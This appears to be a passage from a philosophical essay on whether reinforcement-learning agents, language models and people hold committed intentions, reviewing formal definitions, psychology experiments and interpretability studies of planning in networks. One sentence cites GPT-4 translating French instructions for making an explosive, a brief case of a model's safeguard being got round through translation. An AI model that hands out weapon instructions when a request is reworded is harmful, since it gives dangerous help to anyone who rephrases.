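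Both definitions refer to the agent's utility, which may be unknown, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. An observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They apply the test to agents trained on the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained only on levels with a coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still headed for the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it had intended to get the coin.

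The test can give the wrong result when the guarantee changes something else. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and utility-based definitions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. Few real systems are likely to meet those conditions exactly.

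Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, instead measure how close a policy comes to making an event as likely as possible. They call this the intention quotient:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

Here P_π is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy in the comparison. The denominator is the "scope of agency", or how much difference the agent could have made. Suppose a car's policy gave it a 30 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian, and the chance under other policies ranged from 10 to 90 percent. The quotient is 20/80 = 0.25, which is weak evidence that the car was aiming for a collision. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to states where the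 agent had more influence.

The quotient does not separate intended results from side effects. If a patient's policy guarantees a filling that is certain to hurt, and she could have avoided both, the policy scores 1 for the filling and 1 for the pain. The quotient also treats the agent as having no memory. If the model leaves out pushes, the agent on the line scores 1 for reaching 0 while it is at 5 and 4, and 0 from position 6 onwards. An agent that had adopted 0 as its goal and then reconsidered after the push would have the same scores.

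Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, calculate numerical intentions from observed behaviour. Their "commitment" parameter is a setting that users adjust to trade the reliability of explanations against how much of the agent's behaviour they can interpret, and it does not measure how firmly the agent holds a goal.

None of these definitions requires an adopted goal to rule out competing goals or resist reconsideration. Ward and colleagues distinguish their notion from intentions for the future, so this is no objection to their definition as an account of why an agent acts. But an agent can therefore have intentions in their sense without any of the commitment Bratman describes. At position 4, the maximiser on the line intends to reach 0, because it would be willing to stand still if that guaranteed the same reward. After the push to 6,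 it intends to reach 10, and nothing remains of its earlier intention.

A test for commitment would make a rival goal more attractive while the agent's current goal is still unachieved. Suppose the value of the goal at 10 rises to 13 units when the agent is at 4, on its way to 0. Going to 10 is now worth 7 and going to 0 is worth 6, so a maximiser turns round, whereas a committed agent might carry on to 0 without comparing the two. If going to 10 is the only alternative considered, the committed agent's walk to 0 has no intended outcome under Ward and colleagues' full definition, because going to 10 is already better without any guarantee and the minimal set of outcomes is therefore empty. Yet Bratman regards this kind of case as central to intention.

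## Experiments on commitment in people

Psychologists have run a version of this test on people. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked 50 students in China to steer a hungry character across a grid to either of two restaurants, both equally far from the start, in as few steps as possible. The students earned a bonus for efficient play, and the instructions never mentioned intention or commitment. The researchers told the students that the character had a 10 percent chance of drifting to a neighbouring square on any step.

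On the tenth and last trial, the drift was deliberate. The program waited for the first step that took the character towards one restaurant and away from the other, and then pushed it one square the opposite way. Suppose the character is six steps from each restaurant when a student moves it left. The push leaves it seven steps from the left-hand restaurant and five from the right-hand one, so going left takes two more steps than going right.

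Of the 50 students, 35 (70 percent) still went to the restaurant they had first turned towards. A simulated agent that maximises expected reward did so in none of 50 runs, which is a large difference (Cramér's φ = 0.73, where 1 is the maximum). One trial per person is not much evidence, but random drifts in the earlier trials sometimes also left the original restaurant farther away, and students still went there in 12 of those 14 cases.

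### Four signs of commitment

*Intention beyond Desire* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier abstract with almost the same title, listed four signs of intention that people showed and the maximising agent did not. People stick with a plan after a setback, avoid paths that would tempt them to replan, commit gradually, and plan the next goal before finishing the current one. The push tests only the first of these signs.

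To test whether people avoid tempting paths, the researchers gave 20 students maps with barriers that formed crossroads. One path led to a single restaurant, while the other was just as short but kept both restaurants within reach. The more steps students had walked before the crossroads, the more often they took the path to a single restaurant, which is the main evidence that commitment is gradual. They took it 86 percent of the time after four steps and 65 percent after two, and had no reliable preference after one step or none.

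An online version with different participants gave a weaker result in the same direction, with 64 percent taking the path to a single restaurant after four steps. Participants who reached the crossroads at the start took it only 34 percent of the time, so they apparently preferred to keep their options open until they had decided. Another group saw the same barriers with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both restaurants stayed within reach on either path. This group preferred neither path, which makes it unlikely that people just liked the look of one.

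In the push experiment, students who took longer to show which destination they were heading for were more likely to stick with it. Each extra step multiplied the odds of sticking with it by about 1.2. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that longer deliberation produces firmer commitment. But a student who turns late has also walked farther and has less distance left, so the effect could come from progress toward the destination.

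The evidence for planning ahead comes from 20 students who played a game like Pac-Man. Two targets were always on the screen, and whenever a student reached one, a new one appeared. When the old and new targets were equally far away, students chose the old one about 57 percent of the time (on the fitted model) and set off for it faster, after 353 milliseconds rather than 405. When one target was five steps farther away than the other, students chose the farther one 17 percent of the time if it was the old target, but only 4 percent of the time if it was the new one.

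On the fitted curve, the preference for the old target is equivalent to a little under one step. This is the least convincing of the four signs, because the students had already had time to look at the old target, while the new one had only just appeared. That difference could explain both the faster start and some of the preference.

### What the maximising agent lacks

The simulated agent has no memory of its earlier choices, so these experiments mainly show that people are not memoryless maximisers. This is still informative because, after the push, nothing on the map shows which restaurant the student turned towards first, so anyone who favours that restaurant must have remembered something about the choice.

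They may have retained fairly little. An agent that deducts 3 units for changing goals would also keep going left after the push, because switching saves only two steps. It has to know which goal is its current one, but it still compares the two restaurants and chooses by value. Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a distinctive mental state beyond desire. Their results are better evidence that people keep some record of their choice than that intentions work as Bratman describes, by keeping the agent from comparing the options at all.

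People's choices at the crossroads are harder to explain by a deduction for switching. Someone who has picked a restaurant and now values it more can reach it equally fast by either path, so she should not care which one she takes. She might prefer the path that leads to only one restaurant because it leaves her less to think about, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that working out which path that is also takes thought.

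Researchers can't tell from how often people switch targets whether they compare the new target with the old one. In the Pac-Man game, students chose a new target more often the closer it was. This could happen if they always compared the two targets and gave the old one a small bonus. It could also happen if they used a filter that prompts deliberation only when a rival is clearly better, and the filter's threshold varied a little from trial to trial. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need some evidence of what people consider while they pursue a goal.

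### Filling a net

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) collected evidence of this kind in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. (The first author is Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) Thirty volunteers filled nets with crab, octopus or fish. On each trial, they saw how much of each was on offer and chose one. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched had to throw away their catch. A full net earned 25p and a partly filled one earned nothing. The amounts on offer drifted from trial to trial and sometimes jumped.

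Suppose a participant's net holds 40 units and contains 10 units of crab. The crab offer has fallen to 2 units per trial, while the octopus offer is 8. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with crab will take 15 more trials, while emptying it and filling it with octopus will take only 5. The participant should therefore switch, even though this means losing the crab.

The researchers compared the volunteers with a program that simulates many possible sequences of future offers and chooses the option that fills the net soonest on average. The program predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did, but all the volunteers persisted longer than it would have. This bias was fairly stable from one session to the next, and it grew as the net filled. The program already takes account of how full the net is, so the growth is not just a sensible response to being nearly finished.

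People had a reason to switch when another good became more plentiful, which Holton and colleagues call temptation, or when the current one became scarcer, which they call frustration. As the net filled, both had less influence on what people did, but the influence of temptation fell more. A fixed bonus for the current good would not produce this difference. If someone collecting crab adds 5 to its value, an improvement of 3 in octopus should still matter exactly as much as a decline of 3 in crab. The difference suggests that people were paying less attention to the alternatives.

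Holton and colleagues also tested attention in a session outside the scanner. Before each choice, pictures of the three goods flashed on the screen for half a second, and volunteers then clicked where each had been. They were faster and more accurate at locating the good they were currently collecting, although they knew this task had no effect on the offers. Their accuracy for that good improved the longer they had pursued it, while their accuracy for the others did not change. Volunteers with a larger advantage for the current good also tended to over-persist more (a correlation of 0.50).

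This is closer to Bratman's filter than anything in the restaurant experiments, because a person's current goal affects how she processes things that have nothing to do with the decision. Unlike his filter, the effect is a matter of degree. Alternatives lose influence gradually, and she can still accept a good enough offer.

### The brain region

Holton and colleagues scanned the volunteers' brains as they chose, looking for activity that tracked progress towards a full net, even between decisions. This activity was strongest in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Volunteers whose vmPFC activity tracked their progress more closely tended to over-persist more (a correlation of 0.46) and to favour the current good more in the attention task (0.48).

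This activity climbs steadily as the net fills, but a marker for adopted goals should appear when someone settles on crab as the goal. The activity could instead measure how attractive the goal has become, since the fuller the net is, the more worthwhile it is to finish filling it.

Holton and colleagues also gave the task to 23 people with brain damage, which is a better way to find out what the vmPFC does. It was the only area where damage predicted less over-persistence. The five patients with vmPFC damage filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. They did not choose more randomly, and the same forward-looking program described their choices best.

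The group had only five patients, and the researchers used one-sided tests. But if the finding is right, it counts against the idea that the vmPFC stores the adopted goal. These patients could still collect one good over several trials and fill a net with it, but they were less likely to continue past the point where they should have switched.

### Momentum

People may over-persist in the net task partly because they hate to throw away what they have collected. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, removed this motive by letting people keep their progress when they switched. Participants collected cat, hat and car tokens and earned points for each complete set of seven. On every round, they picked a card that might yield one kind of token. In some blocks of 30 rounds, one kind had an 80 percent chance and the others 20 percent, and the favoured kind changed in the next block.

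When the set closest to completion and the most likely token were of different kinds, participants worked more often on the set closest to completion than on the one matching the likely token. This is sometimes sensible, since the set may be nearly complete. But they did so more often than a program that estimates how soon it can complete each set, and they completed fewer sets than the program did. Telling participants the odds, without saying which kind of token was most likely, reduced this bias but did not remove it.

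Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the bias by a quantity they call momentum:

momentum = fraction of the goal completed × current rate of progress

Suppose a participant has four of the seven cats and no hats when the chance of a cat falls to 20 percent and the chance of a hat rises to 80 percent. On average she needs 3/0.2 = 15 rounds to complete the cats and 7/0.8 = 8.75 for the hats, so a forward-looking agent switches to the hats. The momentum of the cats is 4/7 × 0.2, or about 0.11, while that of the hats is zero. (The full model has an extra term that lets a goal with no progress have some value.) People also have to learn the odds from experience, so after the change the cats will seem more promising than they are.

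In one experiment, the sets required four, six and eight tokens. Someone with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens for either set, but the cats are 50 percent complete and the cars 75 percent. The momentum model, which uses the percentages, predicted participants' choices better than models that use the number of tokens still needed. All the models Aenugu and O'Doherty compared included a tendency to repeat recent choices, so that tendency doesn't account for the momentum model's advantage.

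The momentum formula does not mark any goal as adopted. Every goal has some momentum all the time, and the agent tends to pursue whichever has the most. This fits another of their findings, that people often returned to the most advanced set after leaving it. An agent that had adopted several goals and postponed some might do the same, but the momentum model needs only a value for each goal.

The model did less well with the participants who knew the odds. When Aenugu and O'Doherty compared it with a strategy of finding the most likely token and persisting with it, the model fitted 58 percent of these participants best, down from 72 percent. The participants who fitted the persistence strategy performed better. That strategy is arguably closer to adopting a goal than following momentum is, though it also works by adjusting values.

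Momentum does not explain the restaurant experiment. Suppose a student starts ten steps from each restaurant, takes four steps that bring her closer to both, and turns left. After the push she is seven steps from the left-hand restaurant and five from the other, so she has covered 30 percent of the distance to the restaurant she chose and 50 percent of the distance to the one she did not. The model could predict that she will persist only if it counted her first four steps towards the left-hand restaurant alone, which would require a record of where she meant to go.

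So none of these experiments requires a state with all the features Bratman attributes to intention. A record of the current goal and a bias in its favour would explain most of the results. The restaurant experiment seems to require the record, and the net experiment suggests that the bias affects attention as well as value. A reductionist such as Sinhababu, who already holds that desires direct attention, could accept both conclusions.

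### Committing in the eyes of others

If people commit in order to save thought, they should do it mainly when thinking is hard. The grid in the push experiment had no barriers, so finding a new route took almost no effort. Cheng and colleagues describe an even simpler task from Chu and Schulz (2022). Participants saw cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and chose which to do. They then learned that their choice would demand more of them than the other. Both adults and children aged four to six tended to keep their original goal.

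This is evidence against the view that people persist only when it saves computation on their current task. They may still have acquired a general habit of persisting because it saves computation on other tasks. On Bratman's account, even a good habit will sometimes operate where it has no benefit.

Cheng and colleagues suggest a social explanation instead. People who hunt or travel together need to predict each other, so it helps if each person's goals are easy to read. The researchers think people learn to watch their own behaviour as an observer would, and keep doing so when alone. If they are right, someone may start moving without a clear intention, interpret her own first steps, and come to favour the goal that best explains them. Her next step then makes that goal even easier to read. In the crossroads experiments, a program that inferred destinations from movements identified people's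 destinations sooner than the maximising agent's.

In a follow-up, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the push experiment in four settings, with 50 people in each:

| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant after the push | Showed their destination later than people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a room | 56% | – |
| Beside a computer-controlled character that they believed was another player | 88% | Yes |
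| Beside another person's character | 92% | Yes |
| With someone else in the room reading a book | 86% | No |

The participants were in separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but another person's presence made a large difference each time. The person with the book was not playing or watching the screen, so participants were hardly signalling their destination to him. This fits the idea that having someone present prompts people to act as if someone were watching.

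The timing fits the proposal less well. If people wanted their intentions to be easy to read, they should have shown their destination sooner when another player could see it, but they showed it later. They also tended to avoid the other player's restaurant, ending up at different ones in 70 percent of trials with the computer and 66 percent with a person, although the researchers had told them that this did not matter. Cheng and colleagues think that the players were waiting to see who would claim which restaurant. That is plausible, but it adds a second social motive that works against the wish to be readable. Over half of the people who played alone also persisted, so commitment does not require another player.

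### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues study what happens when people decide in advance how they will pursue a goal. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, links a situation to an action, as in "If it is Saturday morning, I will start on the report." In a 1997 study that Cheng and colleagues describe, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked people in early December to list projects they wanted to complete over the Christmas holiday. Four weeks after the holiday, people with more detailed plans had completed more of their projects.

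People may plan in more detail for the projects they care about most, so detailed plans could be a sign of stronger desire. Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding who makes a detailed plan. The planners and non-planners should then want their goals about equally at the start. If the planners still achieve more, planning itself has helped, which supports Bratman's view that it is useful to settle matters before it is time to act.

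Research on if-then plans is weaker evidence for a difference between adopted goals and attractive options. People who list the projects they hope to finish have probably adopted most of them already, whether or not they plan in detail, so the comparison is between adopted goals with and without specified means. An if-then plan might also help simply as a reminder, without making someone any more settled on her goal. Studies of this kind often rely on people's own reports of what they achieved, whereas the restaurant and net experiments recorded every choice.

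### How people tell desires from intentions

English speakers provided evidence of a different sort when they chose verbs for Malle and Knobe's sentences according to how committed someone seemed. In Malle and Knobe's analysis, people think someone can desire almost anything but can intend only her own actions. People also treat desires as inputs to reasoning and intentions as outputs. Both ideas fit Bratman's theory well.

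Children learn part of this distinction by about age five. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Schult in which children heard stories about people's goals. Five- and seven-year-olds understood that a person fulfills an intention only by carrying out the plan, but three- and four-year-olds did not.

These findings concern only people's concept of intention, and would be much the same if a single process of valuation produced all the behaviour that people describe. Children's behaviour also does not follow their understanding of intention very closely. Cheng and colleagues mention research in which six-year-olds stayed committed to a future goal after a better opportunity appeared, while five-year-olds did not. Yet Schult's five-year-olds already understood what an intention was, and some of the children who kept to their costly kittens were only four. The studies used different tasks and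 different children, so they do not establish whether understanding or commitment develops first, but they are a reason not to infer how people hold their goals from how they talk about them.

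## Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers can read every number inside a trained network and overwrite any of them in the middle of a task, whereas psychologists can seldom change one state in a healthy person's brain and watch what happens. The difficulty is finding which numbers, if any, mark a goal as adopted.

Suppose a network steers a delivery robot toward room A, although room B would do nearly as well. Researchers would need to find a state in the network that appears only once the robot has settled on A, then change it to see whether the robot goes elsewhere. To count as a commitment, the state should also stop B from influencing what the robot does next, and it should persist from step to step, even if B becomes slightly better than A.

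### Reading and changing a network

A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its output from them. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. They might record the activations on thousands of deliveries, note where the robot went each time, and train the probe to predict the destination. If the probe succeeds on new deliveries, the activations contain information about where the robot is going.

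But the network may not use this information. The probe might even have computed the destination itself from the robot's position and a map of the building. Researchers guard against this by using very simple probes, often just weighted sums of the activations, and by checking that the same kind of probe does worse on the network's raw input.

Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations. They may set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from another delivery, or add a pattern associated with room B. If the robot then goes to B, those activations help determine where it goes.

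### Plans in a box-pushing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards and has no separate component for predicting the results of its moves.

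Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions tended to trace connected paths from boxes to targets. Each probe read the activations for only one square, yet it did far better than a probe that read the raw board. The arrows also changed as the network ran. In one puzzle, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed the target for one of the boxes. By altering the activations, the researchers could steer the network into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen.

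Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read such plans without a probe. The network they studied has 96 channels, each with one activation for every square of the board. In 59 of these, the path channels, a high activation indicates which way a box or the player will move from that square. When they changed the activations for box movements to favour a different move, the network made that move 86 percent of the time.

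They also tested whether the network needs to carry its plan from one step to the next. At each step, they erased what certain channels had retained and let the network recompute their contents from the board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 percent, while erasing the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5 percent.

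A maximiser with a complete table of best moves would not need this memory, because the board shows everything relevant. The network apparently needs it because it cannot work out the whole solution in one step. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a network of this kind often pauses before acting, and that its plan changes faster during the pauses. This fits the claim that storing plans is useful when computing power is limited. But a network could also store a half-finished calculation to continue it later, without being committed to the result so far.

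Some path channels come closer to holding an intention for the future. Suppose two boxes have to pass through the same square, the first going up and the second going right. A long-term channel stores "right" for that square well before the first box arrives. Once the first box has passed, the instruction moves to a short-term channel. The network thus stores a later move separately from the one it is about to make.

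The network also has a way of excluding rival paths. When two conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. This could be how the network settles on a path, or just how it compares them. To find out, researchers could use a puzzle with two equally good solutions, wait until one has suppressed the other, and then make the suppressed solution slightly better. If the network keeps to its path but would choose the improved one when starting afresh, then being chosen gives a path some protection beyond its original strength.

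Even a positive result would concern means more than ends. Training gave the network the goal of getting every box onto a target, and it has no other goal to choose. The closest it comes to adopting a goal is selecting which box goes to which target.

### A rhyme before its line

Language models have a much wider range of possible goals. They write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step called sampling usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. This might suggest that a model never computes anything about later words.

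In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this idea by studying how its model Claude writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude might continue "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that an internal representation of "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude began the second. This representation made "rabbit" a more likely ending and influenced the words leading up to it. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses this work in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*.

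Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar planning in much smaller models, starting from one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By adding a pattern to the activations at the end of the first line, they could change both the rhyme and the words before it. The effect on the earlier words matters because a model that only had a strong tendency to end with "rabbit" could write the rest of the line without regard to the ending.

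Williams also considers function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described. A language model given the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", will probably answer "down". Todd and colleagues found an internal pattern that helps produce such answers. When they added this pattern to the activations of a model that had received only the word "common", the model answered "rare". They found different patterns for other tasks, such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital.

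A function vector makes the model carry out a task on whatever word it receives, so it is more general than a tendency to produce a particular word. In this respect it resembles an intention to translate a letter, which applies to each sentence in turn.

### Williams's five marks

Williams compares both kinds of representation with five features that philosophers associate with intentions. The table summarises his comparison.

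| Mark | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge leads someone to put it there, whereas a belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match what is there | Both kinds of representation help to produce the output they represent |
| Distance in time | People can intend to snap their fingers now or to retire in thirty years | The representation of "rabbit" is active several words in advance |
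| Abstraction | An intention can specify an exact dance step or just "a well-paid job" | A representation can concern a single word or a general task |
| Commitment | An intention settles which option to pursue and resists reconsideration | Several candidate words stay active, and sampling decides between them |
| Planning | An intention prompts reasoning about means and rules out conflicting intentions | The need for a rhyme activates suitable words, which then shape the rest of the line |

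Even the directive function is less clear than it first appears. Some philosophers think a state's function depends on its history. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier organisms survive. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word of text that someone else wrote. A representation of "rabbit" may have developed because it improved those predictions, and its effect on the model's own writing may be a by-product. This objection has less force for models also trained on text they generate themselves. Williams adds that a model may activate the same representation while reading a prompt, when it is producing no words for the representation to direct.

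He thinks the resemblance is weakest when it comes to commitment. At the end of the first line, representations of other endings, such as "habit", are active alongside "rabbit", and they all influence what the model writes. If it writes the couplet ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times and with something else the other three. Someone who has decided to go to Denmark may still find Thailand attractive, but she does not keep making arrangements for both.

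The randomness alone would not show a lack of commitment. Bratman's forgetful cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore although he may well ride past it. A model might likewise settle on "rabbit" and occasionally fail to write it. The more serious problem is that the other candidates still affect the words in between, whereas an adopted goal should have filtered them out.

The way a language model works also supports Williams's conclusion. If ten runs begin with the same first line, the model performs essentially the same calculation in each until it samples the first word of the second line, so its internal state at the end of the first line is the same in all ten. If seven runs then end with "rabbit" and three with "habit", that state cannot have fixed the ending, and the difference must arise after the model begins sampling the second line.

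In his summary on PhilPeople, Williams calls the overall result "mixed", because language models have representations that are like intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ways. *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, a paper he co-wrote that is also summarised there, is more favourable. It distinguishes three kinds of intention that an artist might need, and argues that all three may arise in at least some AI models. The two conclusions are compatible, since someone can write a line with a particular ending in view without the kind of commitment that Bratman describes.

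### Whether writing a word settles the matter

A defender of intentions in language models could reply that Williams looks for commitment too early, because the model decides only when it samples a word. Several endings remain possible inside the model, but it can write only one. *Intention Collapse*, a 2026 paper, describes generation in roughly this way, using "collapse" for the change from a rich internal state to a single sequence of words, which loses most of what the state contained.

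A written word has some of the features of an adopted goal. Anyone can identify it, the model uses it to calculate later words, and it stays in the text. It also rules out the other words the model could have written in the same place. But writing "rabbit" at the end of the line is the action itself, and the model no longer needs an intention to write it. An earlier word would settle the ending only if it committed the model to "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line.

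If "rabbit" becomes more likely after the model writes "starving", that need not mean the model has adopted it as an ending. Suppose that "rabbit" has a 70 percent chance at the start of the line and a 99 percent chance once the model has written "His hunger was like a starving". The chance could rise because "habit" is a worse continuation of those words than "rabbit" is. The maximiser on the line from 0 to 10 behaved similarly, since its first step towards one goal brought that goal nearer and so made it the better choice.

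The reply works better for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "I'll end with 'rabbit'" before composing a line, that sentence can guide the line. It could serve as a record of an adopted goal, provided that it keeps the model from considering other endings. But people also write down plans they have not adopted, and a model can write such a sentence and then switch to a different ending.

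A model can carry forward more than written words within a passage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which researchers added representations of known concepts to a model's activations. In some circumstances, the model could detect the added concept. It could also, to some extent, recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from the text it had received. A choice could therefore leave an internal record as well as a written one. Whether models use such records to maintain goals is a separate question.

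### When a preference stops changing

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, provide evidence about when a model settles on an action. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, as it moved through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. Before each move, it wrote out its reasoning, typically about 1,500 tokens, and then chose left, right, up or down.

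Okcu and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off at up to 80 points and made it choose a move immediately, to see which move it favoured at each point. The model gave its eventual move an average probability of 35 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92 percent in the last quarter. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the favoured move never changes. The median commitment point was 49 percent of the way through the reasoning.

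They also looked for written commitment, meaning the first concluding sentence that names the eventual move and is not followed by a sentence naming a different move. They found such a sentence in 753 of 1,276 decisions. In all but one of the 753, the preference had already stopped changing, typically 523 tokens earlier.

Part of this result is unsurprising given the definition. A model that has just written that it should go right will probably go right if it has to choose immediately, and the definition excludes cases where it goes on to name another move. The size of the lead is more informative because it suggests that the preference has usually stabilised before the model writes the concluding sentence. This counts against the idea that writing the conclusion settles the choice.

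Earlier sentences may still have helped to settle the preference. It stabilised before the model mentioned any candidate move in only 37.0 percent of decisions. In the rest, the model had already written about possible moves. Okcu and colleagues also showed that text strongly affects the choice. When they combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 percent, and the move that matched the grid only 13 to 17 percent.

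"Commitment" means much less here than it does for Bratman. Suppose that the model's favoured move at six successive points is left, right, left, right, right, right. The model counts as committed from the fourth point because its favoured move doesn't change after that. If it had reasoned longer and switched back to left, it would not have counted as committed at the fourth point, although its state there would have been the same. Any series of choices has a last change, even if a coin decides each one, so random choices could also count as commitment. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals have a similar problem, because whether an agent has one depends on what she does later.

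The preferences became steadier, so the result does not follow from the definition alone. The chance that the favoured move would change by the next point fell from 13.3 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9 percent in the last. But this would happen if one move gradually became more attractive than the others. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90 percent, it had an 8.9 percent chance of switching at least once more before the end.

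One experiment by Okcu and colleagues comes closer to testing resistance. They interrupted the model's reasoning with a sentence claiming that, after another look at the grid, the second-favourite move was correct. The model always switched to the suggested move when the eventual move had a probability below 70 percent, and still switched in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 95 percent. The model resisted little, although a claim to have checked the grid again could be a reason to reconsider. It became harder to redirect as its confidence grew, but a strong preference would explain this as well as a commitment would. A better test would compare points in the reasoning with the same confidence before and after the preference had stabilised.

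The agent also has no memory of its earlier reasoning, positions or actions. At each move, it receives the current grid and is told whether it has the key. If it decides to go left around an obstacle, it has no record of that decision at the next move. The experiment can therefore show how a preference forms within one decision, but not whether the agent keeps a goal from one decision to the next.

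Okcu and colleagues also looked for signs of commitment in the model's internal states, which they sorted, sentence by sentence, into 12 groups. One group appeared at 14.0 percent of commitment points, compared with 5.9 percent of sentences at similar positions in the same reasoning. But it was also about 1.6 times as common as expected when the favoured move changed. Since a commitment point is usually the last such change, this group looks more like a sign of changing preferences than of having settled.

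Okcu and colleagues had little success controlling the model's choice by editing its activations. A probe could predict fairly well from the activations how decided the model was. Yet adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than adding a random pattern. Replacing all the targeted activations with those from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases. They acknowledge that other edits might work better, but so far they can read this state without having shown that it controls the choice.

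Okcu and colleagues also measured the belief-action gap named in the study's title. They used probes to estimate where the agent believed it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued different positions. The gap is the value the agent lost, by these estimates, by not choosing the best move. After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes located the agent less accurately. This suggests that reasoning does more than improve the agent's information. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. But the inferred values predicted only 45 percent of the agent's moves in new positions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

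### A goal and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in similar grids. One of their tests bears on the difference between an adopted goal and an attractive option. They told the agent to reach the goal square, but removed the door and left the key, so collecting the key served no purpose. The agent reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key.

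In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal does not always suppress this association.

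The key thus influenced the agent's behaviour even though no one had assigned it as a goal. A filter like Bratman's would have ruled out detours to the key but allowed either of the two equally short paths. The high success rate in the first grid shows that the goal usually prevailed, but not whether the model represents the goal differently from the key or just gives it more weight.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. But the prompt marks the goal square, so a probe could locate it from the model's representation of the grid, whether or not the model had adopted it as a goal. To find a representation of an adopted goal, researchers could put two possible destinations in the same grid and tell the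 agent to go to one of them. The probe would have to identify the destination the agent was pursuing, including in runs where the agent could choose for itself.

Other probes were used to predict the agent's next ten moves. They got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5 percent from those after it, compared with 25 percent by guessing. The activations contained much less information about longer sequences. Before reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases, which is far better than the 0.1 percent expected from guessing but weak evidence of a detailed plan. Predictions for sequences of this length were worse after reasoning than before, so reasoning seems to sharpen the choice of the next move while reducing information about later ones.

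### Whether internal evidence is enough

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish an agent's goals. An agent that misjudges where the goal is may walk the wrong way while still trying to reach it. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the grid the probes reconstructed. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because two of the four moves bring the agent closer when the goal lies diagonally across an open grid. The general point still seems right, since the same wrong turn can result from a false belief or from a different goal.

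*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes "a kind of behaviourism" for language models, which assesses traits such as harmless intentions entirely from how a model responds to its inputs. This avoids having to interpret activations, and it may be enough to judge whether a model will reliably behave helpfully. It is less suited to finding out whether a model has adopted a goal, because an agent that compares all its options afresh can behave for a long time just like one that remembers its choice.

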